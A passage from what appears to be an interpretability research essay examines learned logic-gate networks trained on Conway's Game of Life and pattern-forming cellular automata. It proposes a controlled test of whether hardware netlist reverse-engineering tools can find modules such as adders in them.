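The closest inspection of learned gates is *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, by Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google (2025). They trained grids of cells that all run the same gates. At each step, a cell computes its next state from its own bits and those of its eight neighbours.

The first task was Conway's Game of Life, where each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The next state depends on nine bits, one for the cell and one for each of its eight neighbours, so there are 512 possible cases. The trained gates matched the rule in all of them.

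Of the network's 3,199 gates, 336 do something other than pass a value along. An engineer could manage with 26. Three full adders and a half adder reduce the eight neighbours to one bit worth 1, called u, and four bits worth 2 each. The number of live neighbours is 2 or 3 exactly when one of those four bits is 1. If t is the result of that test, then

next state = t AND (u OR current state)

The adders take 17 gates, the test takes seven and the last line takes two, for a total of 26. The learned version has 336, about 13 times as many, although every value in it is 0 or 1. This suggests that the absence of design alone makes a netlist harder to read, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference because some of the 336 gates might not affect the output.

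In a second task, Miotti and colleagues trained cells with eight bits each to turn a random grid into a checkerboard. The learned circuit had 22 active gates, but only five remained after the researchers removed those with no connection to the output. They drew diagrams of the gates learned in both tasks, but they didn't divide the Game of Life circuit into modules or report whether it contains anything like an adder.

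Five gates are easy to read, but the grid's behaviour is less obvious. The pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the training specified a direction. The same gates work on a larger grid and repair the pattern after damaged cells start working again. To explain these behaviours, an analyst has to follow many copies of the five gates over many steps, which is closer to algorithmic recovery than to module identification.

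The circuits for other patterns had more gates, with 465 for coloured stripes and 577 for the outline of a lizard. Miotti and colleagues suggest that the number of gates follows the complexity of the pattern. This result is tentative because there are so few examples and the larger counts may include gates that don't matter.

### A proposed test of netlist tools

None of these papers reports running a netlist recovery tool on learned gates. The tools exist, and the Game of Life is a good place to start because its full behaviour is known and an engineer's version of the circuit contains adders. A researcher could train networks on the rule many times, then try 4-bit addition and digit recognition. A digit network with 48,000 gates is small enough for the tool by Subramanyan and colleagues, which handled the much larger BigSoC.

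The networks should learn their wiring. A half adder needs an XOR and an AND gate that read the same two wires. If 12,000 gates each read a random pair from 12,000 wires, only about one pair of gates in the layer will have the same inputs. Pass-throughs could bring copies of the same wires together in later layers, but an adder search would still find very little in a randomly wired network, whatever functions the gates learned. *LILogic Net* compares fixed wiring with two kinds of learned wiring, so researchers could use its networks to measure this effect.

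The researcher would remove pass-throughs and unconnected gates, run the rest through an ordinary synthesis tool, and then analyse the result. The bitslice search and module matching would look for known functions, the normalised cut would look for densely connected groups, and GNN-RE would label gates by their surroundings. DANA and the state machine tools need flip-flops, which these networks don't have. Those tools could instead analyse the networks in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) or cellular automata, such as a 16 × 16 checkerboard grid, which would have 2,048 flip-flops.

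Four controls would make the results easier to interpret:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An engineer's netlist for the same task, from the same synthesis tool | Whether the tools work on netlists of this kind |
| The trained wiring with gate functions shuffled within each layer | How many matches arise by chance |
| A network trained on random labels | Whether structure appears without a task that divides into parts |
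| The hand-built adders that Petersen and colleagues use to count votes | Whether the tools can find designed logic next to learned logic |

The score should be the share of gates that belong to modules that span several bits and pass an equivalence check. Single gates shouldn't count, since every AND gate matches something in a library. The researcher could also use a tool such as RTLREX to look for a short word-level description of the whole netlist, because a network might compute arithmetic without a separate adder.

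| Result for the learned netlist | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| About as many verified modules as in the engineer's netlist | Training produces familiar modules, so graded values are probably the main obstacle in ordinary networks |
| Few library matches, but more repeated functions than in the shuffled copies | Training builds its own standard parts, and the tools need a new library |
| No more structure than in the shuffled copies | The absence of design defeats these tools even when every value is 0 or 1 |
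| Few modules in the engineer's netlist either | The tools or the score are at fault |

Researchers could apply the first result most confidently to small networks, since a task such as digit recognition may need fewer overlapping features than language does. The third would leave open whether the network has no modules or has modules that the tools can't recognise, the same problem as telling absent hierarchy from erased hierarchy. To narrow this down, a researcher could insert an adder before training, as Quirke and colleagues did with a transformer, and check that the trained network still uses it. If the tools then found the adder but no other modules, the network would be more likely to have no others of the kinds they look for.
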